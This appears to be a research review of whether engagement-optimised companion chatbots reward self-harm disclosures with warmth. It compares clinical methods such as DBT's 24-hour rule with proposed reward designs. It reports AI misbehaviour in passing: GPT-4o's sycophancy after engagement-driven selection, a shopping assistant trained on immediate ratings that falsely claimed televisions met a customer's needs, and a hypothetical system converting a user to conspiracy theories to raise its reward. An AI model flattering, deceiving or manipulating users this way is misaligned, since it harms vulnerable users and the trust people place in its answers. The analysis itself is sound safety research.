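The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users too much. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have settled the matter before release, so managers had to weigh the team's unease against the figures. They released HH on the basis of the figures. Many users complained immediately, and the company began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

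The return to an earlier version did not end the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Chai had already shown that selection can increase engagement without retraining a chatbot. The GPT-4o case shows how choosing between whole versions can lead a company to release a sycophantic one. If users like a sycophantic version, it will do better in an A/B test that measures preference and daily return, whatever made it sycophantic. Differences between versions could come from training on user feedback, as some did here, or from chance. A company that never trained on engagement could therefore still make its chatbot more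 sycophantic by repeatedly keeping the version that brought the most people back.

The case can't show how much selection contributed, because OpenAI had also trained the update on user feedback. OpenAI had used such feedback before. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of replies, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day.

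The A/B test also provides little evidence about self-harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The company could see that people returned more often, but not whether HH treated users who disclosed self-harm differently from users with ordinary requests.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 validated users less and was better at recognising mental health problems. Some users said they had lost a friend. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looks at whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

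Some users still had access to GPT-4o, and they protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day. The protesters complained, among other things, that its successor was cold. Once people are attached to a very warm chatbot, making it cooler may upset the users who depend on it most.

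### Warmth after self-harm, before and after training

No published study shows that training for engagement makes a chatbot warmer specifically after disclosures of self-harm. Chai and Meta measured engagement across all topics. Williams and colleagues measured encouragement of other harmful acts, as did Eshuijs and colleagues. Zhang, Xie and colleagues measured approval of people who were in the wrong.

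The closest evidence from real products is Chu and colleagues' comparison of chatbots, in which warmth seemed to depend more on users' distress for Character.AI and Replika than for GPT-4.1. Engagement training could have caused that difference, but so could the apps' characters, their instructions to the model, or the kinds of people who use them.

A company could test the effect by sending the same paired messages to a chatbot before and after engagement training. Suppose the share of warm replies rises from 60% to 80% after messages about self-harm, and from 40% to 60% after messages that express the same low mood without self-harm. The chatbot has become warmer overall, but the contingency, which is the difference between the two shares, is still 0.2. If warm replies to low mood had risen only to 45%, the contingency would have grown to 0.35, and engagement training would be the likely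 cause.

With Chai's method the test would be simpler still, because each reply that the reward model chooses leaves three rejected drafts for comparison.

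## How clinicians give support without rewarding self-injury

Kindness after an injury may help to keep a patient's self-injury going, but coldness can drive the patient away from help. Therapists faced this problem long before companion chatbots existed, and they usually respond by staying just as kind but changing when they show it.

Marsha Linehan, the American psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), had been a patient herself. *First do no harm* (Lawson and Farquharson, 2025) recounts from her memoir that she thought hospital staff had reinforced her suicidal behaviour by trying to help her. But when she and her colleagues tried purely behavioural methods with suicidal patients, the patients felt that nobody accepted their distress. Many left therapy, and some attempted suicide. The team then put more emphasis on acceptance, which left some patients feeling hopeless.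 DBT tries to combine acceptance with change.

### Attention on a schedule

The most direct way to remove a contingency is noncontingent support, which behaviour therapists call noncontingent reinforcement. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes versions in which it comes at fixed intervals, at varying intervals or continuously. (The name is awkward, because attention that comes regardless isn't meant to reinforce anything.)

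Timothy Vollmer, Brian Iwata and colleagues tested the method in 1993 with three people with developmental disabilities. They first ran a functional analysis to confirm that attention was maintaining each person's self-injury. A therapist then gave attention at set times and did not respond to the self-injury. The attention was almost continuous at first, and as self-injury stayed low, the therapist gradually lengthened the gaps to about five minutes.

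Self-injury fell sharply, for two likely reasons that the experiment can't fully separate. Hurting oneself no longer brought extra attention, and people who already have plenty of attention have less need to seek it. The second effect should weaken as the gaps grow longer.

A fixed schedule can also reward self-injury by accident. If the five minutes happen to end just after someone has hurt themselves, the attention follows the injury, much as food happened to follow whatever Skinner's pigeons were doing. A therapist can reduce this risk by waiting a few seconds before giving the attention.

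### More attention for something safer

In differential reinforcement, clinicians give more attention for a safer alternative than for the harmful behaviour. In the version that Vollmer and colleagues compared with scheduled attention, the alternative was a period without self-injury. The therapist gave attention at the end of the period, but restarted it if the person self-injured before then.

Both methods worked well, but they treat a struggling person very differently. Suppose the period is five minutes and someone hurts themselves every two minutes. On a fixed schedule, they get attention 12 times an hour. Under differential reinforcement, they get none until they injure themselves less often, so the people who are struggling most get the least attention.

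Clinicians can also teach people a safer way to get the same response. Carr and Durand (1985), in *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, worked with four children with developmental disabilities whose problem behaviours included aggression, tantrums and self-injury. They first checked whether each child behaved worse when tasks were hard or when adults gave them little attention, then taught the child a suitable phrase. A child who wanted attention learned to ask whether they were doing good work, and the teacher praised them. A child who was stuck learned to say that they didn't understand, and the teacher helped.

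Problem behaviour fell only when the phrase got the child the same thing the behaviour had. Carr and Durand proposed that the behaviour and the phrase served the same purpose, so strengthening one should weaken the other.

The results can also carry over to new teachers. Durand and Carr (1992), in *An analysis of maintenance following functional communication training*, compared the method with time-out, in which a teacher briefly withdraws attention after problem behaviour. Both reduced problem behaviour at first. But when the students met new teachers who knew nothing about their treatment, those who had been through time-out went back to their old behaviour. The students who had learned to ask for attention could ask the new teachers for it, and their improvement lasted.

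Durand and Moskowitz, in *Functional Communication Training*, count hundreds of published demonstrations of the method since 1985, though researchers are less likely to publish failures. The method is weaker when the old behaviour still gets a response. Kelley, Lerman and Van Camp (2002), in *The Effects of Competing Reinforcement Schedules on the Acquisition of Functional Communication*, taught three people to ask for what they wanted while their problem behaviour still sometimes produced it. For two of them, the training worked best when the therapists also stopped rewarding the problem behaviour, physically blocked it, or did both.

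A teenager could learn to text a friend "can you come over?" before a bad evening gets worse. But asking won't work if the friend usually says no and always comes after an injury.

### Why withdrawing attention is dangerous

Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that has maintained a behaviour. If attention maintains someone's self-injury, the people around them stop responding to it. The self-injury should become less frequent over time, but it may first get worse, which behaviour therapists call an extinction burst.

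*Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995) found bursts in 24% of 113 data sets on various behaviours. Bursts may be more likely when the behaviour is self-injury. Behaviorist Book Club reprints the abstract of a 1999 analysis of 41 data sets from people in treatment for self-injury. Nearly half of the data sets showed a burst or an increase in aggression, but both were much less common when therapists combined extinction with other treatment.

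A burst of self-injury is more dangerous than a burst of shouting because it can cause lasting damage, and for someone who is also suicidal it could be fatal. The people around them may also give in at the worst moment. A parent who ignores minor injuries for a week and then rushes to help after a serious one has made attention depend on severity.

Even a perfectly consistent response can reduce self-injury only if attention maintains it. When self-injury persists because it relieves distress, extinction (withholding attention) would remove support but leave the main reinforcer, relief, in place.

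### The 24-hour rule

Outside specialist disability services, the best-known attempt to avoid rewarding self-injury with attention is the 24-hour rule in dialectical behavior therapy (DBT). In standard DBT, patients learn skills for coping with distress and can call their therapist between sessions for help using them. But after a suicide attempt or self-harm, the therapist gives no coaching by phone for 24 hours, according to Psychotherapy Academy's *The 24-hour rule in DBT*, a training course for clinicians.

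The rule limits extra contact but doesn't cancel the next appointment. Therapists are still supposed to make sure that patients who are injured or in immediate danger can get emergency care. At the next session, patient and therapist review the events that led to the self-harm and look for points where something else might have helped.

Psychotherapy Academy gives a practical and a behavioural reason for the rule. DBT treats self-harm as the patient's own solution to a problem, and coaching is meant to offer a better one. The practical reason is that coaching comes too late once the patient has hurt themselves and feels calmer. The behavioural reason is that a caring phone call soon after self-harm might reinforce it.

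*Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* notes that many of these patients find it hard to ask for help, so therapists also encourage them to call before they injure themselves. This resembles Carr and Durand's method, because calling gives patients a way to get the therapist's attention without self-injury.

*Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has just had a bad exam result and feels a strong urge to self-harm. The therapist acknowledges how hard the patient worked and how worried they are, then helps them plan the rest of the evening. If the risk is high enough, the therapist also helps the patient make their surroundings safer.

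The rule goes further than removing a reward, because it makes coaching less likely after self-harm than before it. Suppose a patient who calls before self-harm reaches the therapist 80% of the time, and one who calls within 24 hours after it gets no coaching. The contingency between self-harm and coaching is then 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, whereas with noncontingent support it would be zero. The rule therefore gives patients a reason to call early, but it also gives those who have already hurt themselves a reason to hide it, because they can still get coaching if they don't mention the injury.

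### How far anyone has tested the rule

The evidence for DBT as a whole is fairly good. Lawson and Farquharson cite a systematic review of 75 trials, which found that DBT reduced self-harm, although most of the trials were small and at high risk of bias. No trial appears to have compared DBT with and without the 24-hour rule, so nobody knows whether the rule helps, makes no difference or does harm that the rest of the treatment outweighs.

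*Dialectical Behavior Therapy for High Suicide Risk* (Linehan, Korslund and colleagues, 2015) compared standard DBT with a version that emphasised skills training and a version that had individual therapy but no skills training. Suicide attempts fell by similar amounts in all three groups, while non-suicidal self-injury improved more in the two groups that learned skills. This suggests that learning other ways to cope matters a good deal for non-suicidal self-injury, but the study did not test the rule separately.

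There is little research even on the phone calls. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology*, a 2021 review, found no randomised trials of what the calls add to DBT. It describes one study in which patients who had more contact between sessions were more satisfied, were more likely to stay in treatment and had fewer psychosocial problems by the end. This may be because patients who are doing well find it easier to call, but nothing in the study suggests that frequent contact is harmful in itself.

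These calls are also much less frequent than conversations with a companion chatbot. *Phone coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (2018) followed 51 adults with borderline personality disorder, whose therapists received an average of about 2.5 calls a month.

Psychotherapy Academy teaches that the rule does not apply to adolescents. Brown and Plener describe a randomised trial in which DBT for adolescents reduced self-injury more than the comparison treatment, and the improvement lasted at least a year afterwards. If the therapists in that trial did not use the rule, young people can benefit from DBT without it. The exception matters here because many of the people most at risk from companion chatbots are adolescents.

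### Letters that come regardless

Some hospitals have tried scheduled support on a much larger scale, by post. In a San Francisco study reported in 2001, the psychiatrist Jerome Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal thoughts and had not continued treatment. They sent about half of them 24 short, friendly letters over five years, saying that the staff hoped they were well and asking for nothing in return. In the first two years, 1.8% of the people who received letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of the others, but the gap later narrowed.

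Gregory Carter and colleagues (2005) sent eight postcards over a year to people in Newcastle, Australia, who had been treated in hospital after self-harm. The cards came on the same dates whether or not the person had harmed themselves again. About 15% of this group returned to hospital after further self-harm, compared with 17% of those who received no cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the postcard group had 101 of these readmissions in total, compared with 192 in the other group, which was about the same size.

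The cards therefore made little difference to how many people came back, and the gap came from people who returned repeatedly. One might expect this if the cards gave a few isolated people some contact that didn't depend on a crisis. But a few people could also have produced the whole result even if the cards had no effect.

Later trials were less encouraging. In Christchurch, New Zealand, Annette Beautrais and colleagues (2010) sent six postcards and found no clear benefit after accounting for people's earlier self-harm. In Tehran, Hossein Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues (2011) found fewer suicide attempts in a trial of 2,300 people, but no clear effect on the kind of self-injury people most often do without suicidal intent. Katherine Anne Comtois and colleagues (2019) sent 11 text messages over a year to American soldiers and marines with suicidal thoughts. The messages had no clear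 effect on either main outcome, though 9% of recipients attempted suicide, compared with 15% of those who didn't receive them.

These trials show that sending caring cards or messages on a schedule is probably safe and may prevent some suicide attempts. They can't show that the benefit comes from sending them whether or not the person self-harms, because the comparison groups received none. To test that, researchers would have to compare regular cards with the same number of cards sent only after self-harm, and ethics committees would be unlikely to allow that.

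### People who call helplines very often

Crisis lines have to decide how much attention to give people who call many times a week. Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2015) found that 2.6% of callers to Lifeline, an Australian helpline, made 60% of the calls. Helplines that limit these callers to short conversations free up time for others, but may turn away someone with nobody else to talk to.

Aves Middleton and colleagues (2014) reviewed the strategies that helplines use or recommend. Some limit the number or length of calls, while others give the caller a regular counsellor or write an individual plan. A helpline can also ring the person at agreed times, so its attention doesn't depend on how bad the caller feels or says they feel. Helplines have evaluated few of these strategies, so there is little evidence that planned calls work better than limits.

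### When limits become punishment

Critics of the 24-hour rule worry about services applying behavioural ideas without the rest of the therapy. Emergency staff have justified cold treatment by calling patients attention-seeking, and "we mustn't reinforce it" can be a more respectable way of saying the same thing. The idea also suits services with too few staff, because it gives them a reason to spend less time with patients.

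The best-known example was Serenity Integrated Mentoring, an English scheme that placed police officers in community mental health teams to work with people who often came to emergency services in crisis. Patients and campaigners objected that the scheme threatened people with sanctions and led services to withhold care. In 2023 NHS England told local services to stop using sanctions, withholding care and involving police in planned treatment of this kind.

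England's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), had already taken a similar position in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. NICE tells staff not to respond to frequent self-harm with aversive treatment, punitive approaches or criminal justice measures. It also asks them to follow up within 48 hours of a psychosocial assessment if there are continuing concerns about the person's safety. It still recommends that clinicians consider the adolescent version of DBT when a young person self-harms often and has serious difficulty managing emotions.

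DBT can also feel punitive. Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight people who had bad experiences of the therapy and seven staff who had delivered it. One patient remembered staff treating her crying as interfering with therapy, and another said the therapy's "punishments" made people feel ashamed. Because the study focused on bad experiences, it can't show how common they are. But a therapist's neutral intent doesn't help much if the patient experiences a limit as punishment.

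DBT clinicians reply that the rule moves attention earlier rather than taking it away. A patient who would have had a long call after self-harm can have the same call an hour before, when it might prevent an injury.

That is a good answer if patients can actually reach someone before they self-harm. Liljedahl and colleagues note that phone coaching is among the hardest parts of DBT to provide and the part services most often leave out, often because it burdens therapists. If a service discourages contact after self-harm but has nobody to answer the phone beforehand, it only takes attention away. The answer also offers little to a patient whose urges come on too quickly for a call, or who called and couldn't get through.

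### What carries over to a chatbot

A chatbot doesn't tire, so it can give noncontingent support (support that doesn't depend on whether the user has self-injured) more easily than a human therapist can. It can also respond attentively when a user first shows signs of having a bad evening, as a DBT therapist would, and help them work out how to ask a friend for company.

A therapist's appointment takes place whether the week has been good or bad, and a postcard arrives without the patient having to ask. A companion chatbot has no real equivalent of this kind of fixed schedule, because it mostly waits for the user to write. Even if every reply is equally warm, the user decides when to get one, and may open the app mainly when they feel worst. An app could send messages at set times, but companies also use such messages to bring people back to the app.

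It would be dangerous for a chatbot to copy the 24-hour rule. DBT therapists explain the rule to patients in advance and know their history, and patients have another appointment coming. A chatbot may be the only one a user has told. Zhu and colleagues point out that text gives no direct information about how severe an injury is or what dangers surround the person, and that people in an acute crisis may be unable or unwilling to type. A chatbot that stopped responding after a disclosure could leave someone alone when they needed urgent medical help, and would teach other users not to mention self-harm. Deliberate extinction is even harder to justify, because nobody would be there to notice an extinction burst.

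A chatbot also rarely knows what a user's self-injury, or a message about it, does for them. Carr and Durand tested each child before choosing a phrase to teach, and DBT therapists work out over weeks what tends to follow a patient's self-harm. Liljedahl and colleagues explain that identical requests for support can serve different functions. Calling during a strong urge is skilful if the person can't yet get through it alone. But when someone calls repeatedly to be told that nothing bad will happen, each reassurance may make it harder for them to learn to manage without it.

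Liljedahl and colleagues interviewed 17 Swedish DBT psychologists, who saw this as a central difficulty. The psychologists thought AI might help patients practise their skills between sessions, but doubted that it could distinguish validation that supports change from validation that helps a problem continue. They were imagining a chatbot that worked alongside a therapist who already knew the patient, and none of them tested a particular chatbot for the study.

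## Reward designs that would avoid rewarding harmful disclosures

A therapist can choose to be as attentive before a crisis as after one. Developers can't make that choice in each of millions of conversations, but they choose what to reward a model for. Research on AI training suggests five ways to change that reward. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on disclosures of self-harm, so the evidence comes from shopping advice, simulated recommendations and companies' own safety tests.

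Any reward design should stop a chatbot from responding most affectionately to harmful disclosures. It should also ensure that someone who has just hurt themselves gets as much kindness as they need, which can conflict with the first goal.

### Taking engagement out of training

The simplest change is to stop using engagement metrics. The developer still trains the model on judgements of quality, perhaps from paid raters or clinicians, but no longer rewards it for long conversations or return visits. The developer also stops using those metrics to choose between versions, because A/B tests based on them could reintroduce the incentive removed from training.

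This removes a pressure that could increase the contingency, but not the contingency a model starts with. In the earlier worked example, choosing the most engaging of four drafts raised the contingency from 0.15 to 0.34. Without that step, it would still be 0.15.

A company that depends on engagement might prefer to remove the engagement signal only from conversations that show distress. Detection software will miss some distress, especially when people write indirectly. Excluding a conversation also doesn't exclude the return visits that follow it. Someone who discloses self-harm on Monday and comes back on Tuesday to talk about football still improves Tuesday's figures. To prevent this, the company would have to leave that user out of the metric for a while, which means keeping a record of who has disclosed self-harm. And a model that has learned to hold people's attention in other conversations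 may do the same in the excluded ones.

Raters are not a perfect substitute for users either. Williams and colleagues argue that any form of feedback is at least somewhat imperfect and can be gamed. A rater who reads one warm reply to a disclosure will probably approve of it, often rightly, without seeing that the chatbot is less warm about everything else.

Anderson and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies keep ordinary training for most purposes but also offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being. Companies would disclose what each mode is optimised for, and users would choose whether to switch the well-being mode on. Giving users that choice is meant to guard against paternalism. But a lonely user on a bad night may prefer whichever mode comforts them most, so an optional mode could fail to reach some of the people it would help most.

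Anderson and colleagues also consider whether companies could change only the product, for example by giving the chatbot clearer roles, and not the training. They argue that a model trained for short-term approval would still undermine such features.

Removing engagement signals takes little away from users who need warmth, because nothing in the design makes the chatbot colder. However, Meta's characters preached and refused less as the company trained them for engagement, so a developer who gave up that training could lose this benefit unless it found another way to reduce preaching and refusals.

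### Penalising the gap in warmth

A developer could also target the contingency directly, with a reward such as

R = quality − λ × |gap|

Here *quality* is the raters' score, the gap is the contingency between harmful disclosures and warm replies, and λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. The vertical bars mean the gap's absolute value. Without them, a model could earn extra reward by replying coldly whenever someone mentioned self-harm.

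The formula has a loophole, because a chatbot that is cold to everyone has no gap. The table compares three hypothetical chatbots, with λ = 0.5. The quality scores assume that raters find constant warmth slightly more tiresome than constant coolness.

| Chatbot | Warm after disclosures | Warm after other messages | Quality | R | R with a bonus for ordinary warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectively warm | 80% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
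| Cool with everyone | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Warm with everyone | 80% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Under the simple formula, the cool chatbot scores highest, and people in distress lose most of the warmth they had. The last column adds 0.2 times the share of ordinary messages that get a warm reply, which is enough for the warm chatbot to score highest. Too large a bonus would make a chatbot effusive about routine tasks such as spreadsheets. It may be safer to set a floor, where the developer rejects any version that responds warmly to fewer than, say, 70% of disclosures, then applies the simple formula to the remaining versions. This also selects the warm chatbot, and it guarantees the people most at risk a minimum rate of warm replies.

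A developer can't calculate the gap from one conversation because it depends on many replies. The developer could estimate it during training with the paired test described earlier, although small samples would make the estimate noisy. With 200 pairs like those in the earlier example, a chatbot with no real gap would still show a gap of about 0.04 on average by chance.

Measuring warmth is harder than counting pairs. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbots in 800 conversations with a language model that played four adult users. In some conversations the user came to treat the chatbot as human, grew attached to it or depended on it, and in others the same user did none of these. The researchers tried to separate empathy from encouraging dependence. When a user was openly distressed, they scored ordinary empathy as neutral on their measures of dependence and gave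 higher scores only to replies that encouraged the user to depend on the chatbot.

Two models judged the replies, one of them the same model that had played the users. Their scores correlated at 0.80 across all the conversations, but the average correlation within any one chatbot's conversations was only 0.47. The judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons with ordinary conversations, and in seven of those they disagreed about the direction of the effect. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how each judge used the bottom of the scale. A gap penalty depends on this kind of comparison within a single chatbot, so a model could close the gap by one judge's scores while still showing a large gap by another's.

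The developer also has to decide which kinds of attention the gap should include. A chatbot ought to respond differently to self-harm, for instance by asking whether the person is safe and staying on the subject. If the penalty covered every kind of attention, the model would learn to ask fewer of those questions or to ask everyone about their injuries. It would make more sense to compare only affection, such as endearments and declarations of closeness.

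### Rewarding safer coping and human contact

In this design, graders give a higher score to replies that help the user towards another person or a safer way of coping. This resembles differential reinforcement, but the model can be rewarded without any change in what the user is rewarded for. A model that suggests calling a friend earns its point whether or not the user calls. It could also score well by adding a helpline number to ten affectionate sentences, while the user still receives the same attention for disclosing self-harm.

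To change which behavior it reinforces, the chatbot would have to respond at least as warmly to other ways of seeking support as it does to disclosures of self-harm. It might show interest when someone says they texted a friend, or when they write early in the evening, before things get bad. Graders would therefore need to score replies to those messages as well as replies to disclosures.

OpenAI has published the most detailed results for this general kind of training. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company trained an update to GPT-5 to encourage real-world relationships and direct people at risk to crisis lines. More than 170 clinicians contributed, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

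| | Emotional reliance | Self-harm and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that met OpenAI's standards in automated tests, before the update | 50% | 77% |
| The same, after the update | 97% | 91% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in live use | 80% | 65% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 42% | 52% |

These are large improvements on difficult conversations. The tests don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use, because OpenAI builds them from near worst-case examples. These are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The size of the gain also depends on the test. On a separate set of conversations about intent to self-harm, OpenAI reports a rise from 87% to 93% for the same two versions.

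None of this measures how much warmer a chatbot's replies to harmful disclosures are than its replies to ordinary messages. OpenAI says its emotional reliance test checks that the model doesn't produce content disallowed by the company's policies on unhealthy dependence. A reply can pass and still be far more affectionate than the chatbot's reply to an ordinary message. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts would give a model somewhat inconsistent feedback.

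One of OpenAI's own examples shows how hard it is to point people elsewhere. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks them, explains that it wants to add to what people give them and not replace it, and says they deserve human connection too. It then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. That question could be useful, since the answer might reveal what goes wrong with other people, but it also invites the user to send the chatbot another message.

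The main risk of rewarding referrals is that they become formulaic. If every mention of a parent, friend or helpline earns reward, the model will learn to mention one every time, even to a teenager whose parents are the problem. It may also learn to end the conversation there. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) compare an abrupt refusal to a therapist who walks out when the conversation gets difficult. They cite research linking premature endings in therapy to poorer outcomes, but add that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

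Graders would do better to check whether the suggestion fits what the user has said. Helping someone write a message to a friend they have mentioned, then keeping them company until the friend answers, should score higher than a paragraph about the importance of support networks. This kind of grading is slower and more expensive. It also can't help much when the user has no one to write to, so the design is hardest on isolated people, who may hear each referral as a reminder that they are alone.

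### Waiting to see how things turn out

Raters usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends. At that point they have to guess what will happen next, and the chatbot may have influenced the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference between judging then and judging later, which in simplified form is

- immediate rating = the value of the outcomes that the user expects
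- hindsight rating = the value of the outcomes that actually follow, or that a simulation predicts

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight rating that way if the simulation predicts the result of the user's decision without access to the chatbot's messages.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant that could see product features the customer couldn't. Simulated customers rated the assistant either right after the conversation or after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and a separate model was trained on each set of ratings. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted, while the other model said that none did.

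The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the finished assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the better assistant from the worse one until they saw what they had bought. A company relying on end-of-chat ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two.

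Developers could apply hindsight training to self-harm by asking users a day or a week later whether a conversation had helped. A reply that felt wonderful at midnight but kept someone awake until four would then score lower than if they had rated it immediately. However, people often don't notice what reinforces their behaviour, so a user could still be grateful for a reply that made another disclosure more likely. Users strongly attached to the chatbot would rate such a reply even more favourably.

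Simulation is less promising here than in shopping, because no one knows how a tender reply affects self-injury over the following month, whereas a television either has the right resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues show that errors in the simulation needn't give the model an incentive to deceive anyone, but they would still teach it the wrong behavior. If the simulation assumed that warmth after an injury always helps, the model would learn to respond to injuries with more warmth.

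Real outcomes would be better evidence. Anderson and colleagues describe several signals that take different amounts of resources to collect. The one that takes the least scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. A more resource-intensive method trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early messages, and the most intensive compares whole conversations by their eventual results. They suggest using optional follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

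Morrin and colleagues want researchers to record what the chatbot wrote and what happens to the person, including any urge to continue the chat and how they slept that night. They also propose linking donated transcripts with health records, which could show hospital admissions and self-harm. These data are among the most sensitive, and the proposed safeguards include collecting as little as possible, storing names separately and restricting access to secure research systems. A company would need separate consent before training on data donated for safety research.

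Even with good records, it would be hard to tell which design had helped. Suppose that 20% of users who disclose self-harm hurt themselves again within a month, and that a better design would cut this to 18%. A company would need about 6,000 such users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If disclosures of self-harm were equally common, the company would need 4 million weekly users per version to find 6,000 who disclosed it, or 40 million if only one in ten agreed to a follow-up. ChatGPT has enough users for this comparison, but most companion apps don't. It would be even harder to trace an injury to a single reply.

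If the company measured self-harm by what users later told the chatbot, the model would earn reward whenever people stopped mentioning it, which it could achieve by making disclosure unpleasant. The company therefore has to measure self-harm outside the conversation and account for people who don't answer, since they may include those who came to most harm.

### Removing the incentive to influence the user

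The designs so far try to reward better behaviour. Another approach tries to ensure that the model gains nothing by changing the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be like. A person's preferences are an example, and someone's attachment to a chatbot arguably is too.

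A tender reply can lead to a return visit by several paths. It might be useful, and the user comes back for more useful advice, or it might deepen the user's attachment. A path-specific objective counts only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

reward = value of the reply, given the attachment that a default reply would have produced

Suppose 50% of users return the next day after a plain, supportive reply and 60% return after an intensely tender one, and the whole difference is due to attachment. Training on return visits favours the tender reply. Under the path-specific objective, the developer calculates both rates as if attachment had developed as it does after the plain reply. Both rates are then 50%, so the tender reply has no advantage.

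Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it has no incentive to push them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path and has no incentive to help them.

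In a second simulation, a system recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever it showed them. The path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than ordinary training did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

That drift matters a great deal for self-harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate thing is stable, meaning that it is unlikely to go wrong unless someone is trying to change it. But the reinforcement hypothesis is about harm that no one is trying to cause. A chatbot that learned tenderness from human writing could keep rewarding disclosures as a side effect, even with no incentive to do so. Like deleting the engagement signal, the method would remove the added pressure from engagement but leave the original contingency in place, and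 it is far more complicated. It also needs a good model of how each user would have felt after a reply they never received, which experiments generally can't supply when effects build up over many steps.

Leaving the user unchanged poses a deeper problem, because people who hurt themselves often want to change, and a good listener might help them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when that person wants different things at different times.

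One possible reward design scores every action by what the person wants at that moment, but this can reward a system for changing what the person wants. In one example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure loses 100 points by his original preferences, but each later one gains 100 by his new ones, so over a long enough period the system gets the highest score by converting him. A companion chatbot could similarly raise its score by making someone dependent on it, if that person then sincerely approved of what it did.

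Another answer is to stick to the preferences the person started with. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants and then serves those wishes indefinitely. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Sticking to initial preferences would be a poor way to respect someone who believes that self-harm is the only thing that works.

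Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each one either leaves room for undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem. Chatbot designers would probably need to choose openly which changes in users to support, such as more contact with friends, and accept that the choice is a value judgement.

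### What developers say they train for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. A user whose disclosures the chatbot had reinforced would also return daily, so return rates can't distinguish help from dependence. OpenAI also said that it had changed how it uses feedback after the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, but gave no details.

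OpenAI's later aims are more specific about relationships. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users it believes are under 18, the model should also avoid romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need more support, it should encourage them to talk to parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. Astra did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance and self-harm for this age group, although the largest gains were on other subjects. OpenAI also tests conversations in which the risk of self-harm becomes clear only across several messages, and reports significant gains on those.

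Anthropic said in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it doesn't want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give that support and help them find other sources of it. Anthropic has also published results from long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but Morrin and colleagues note that these were overall scores and didn't show how replies changed from turn to turn.

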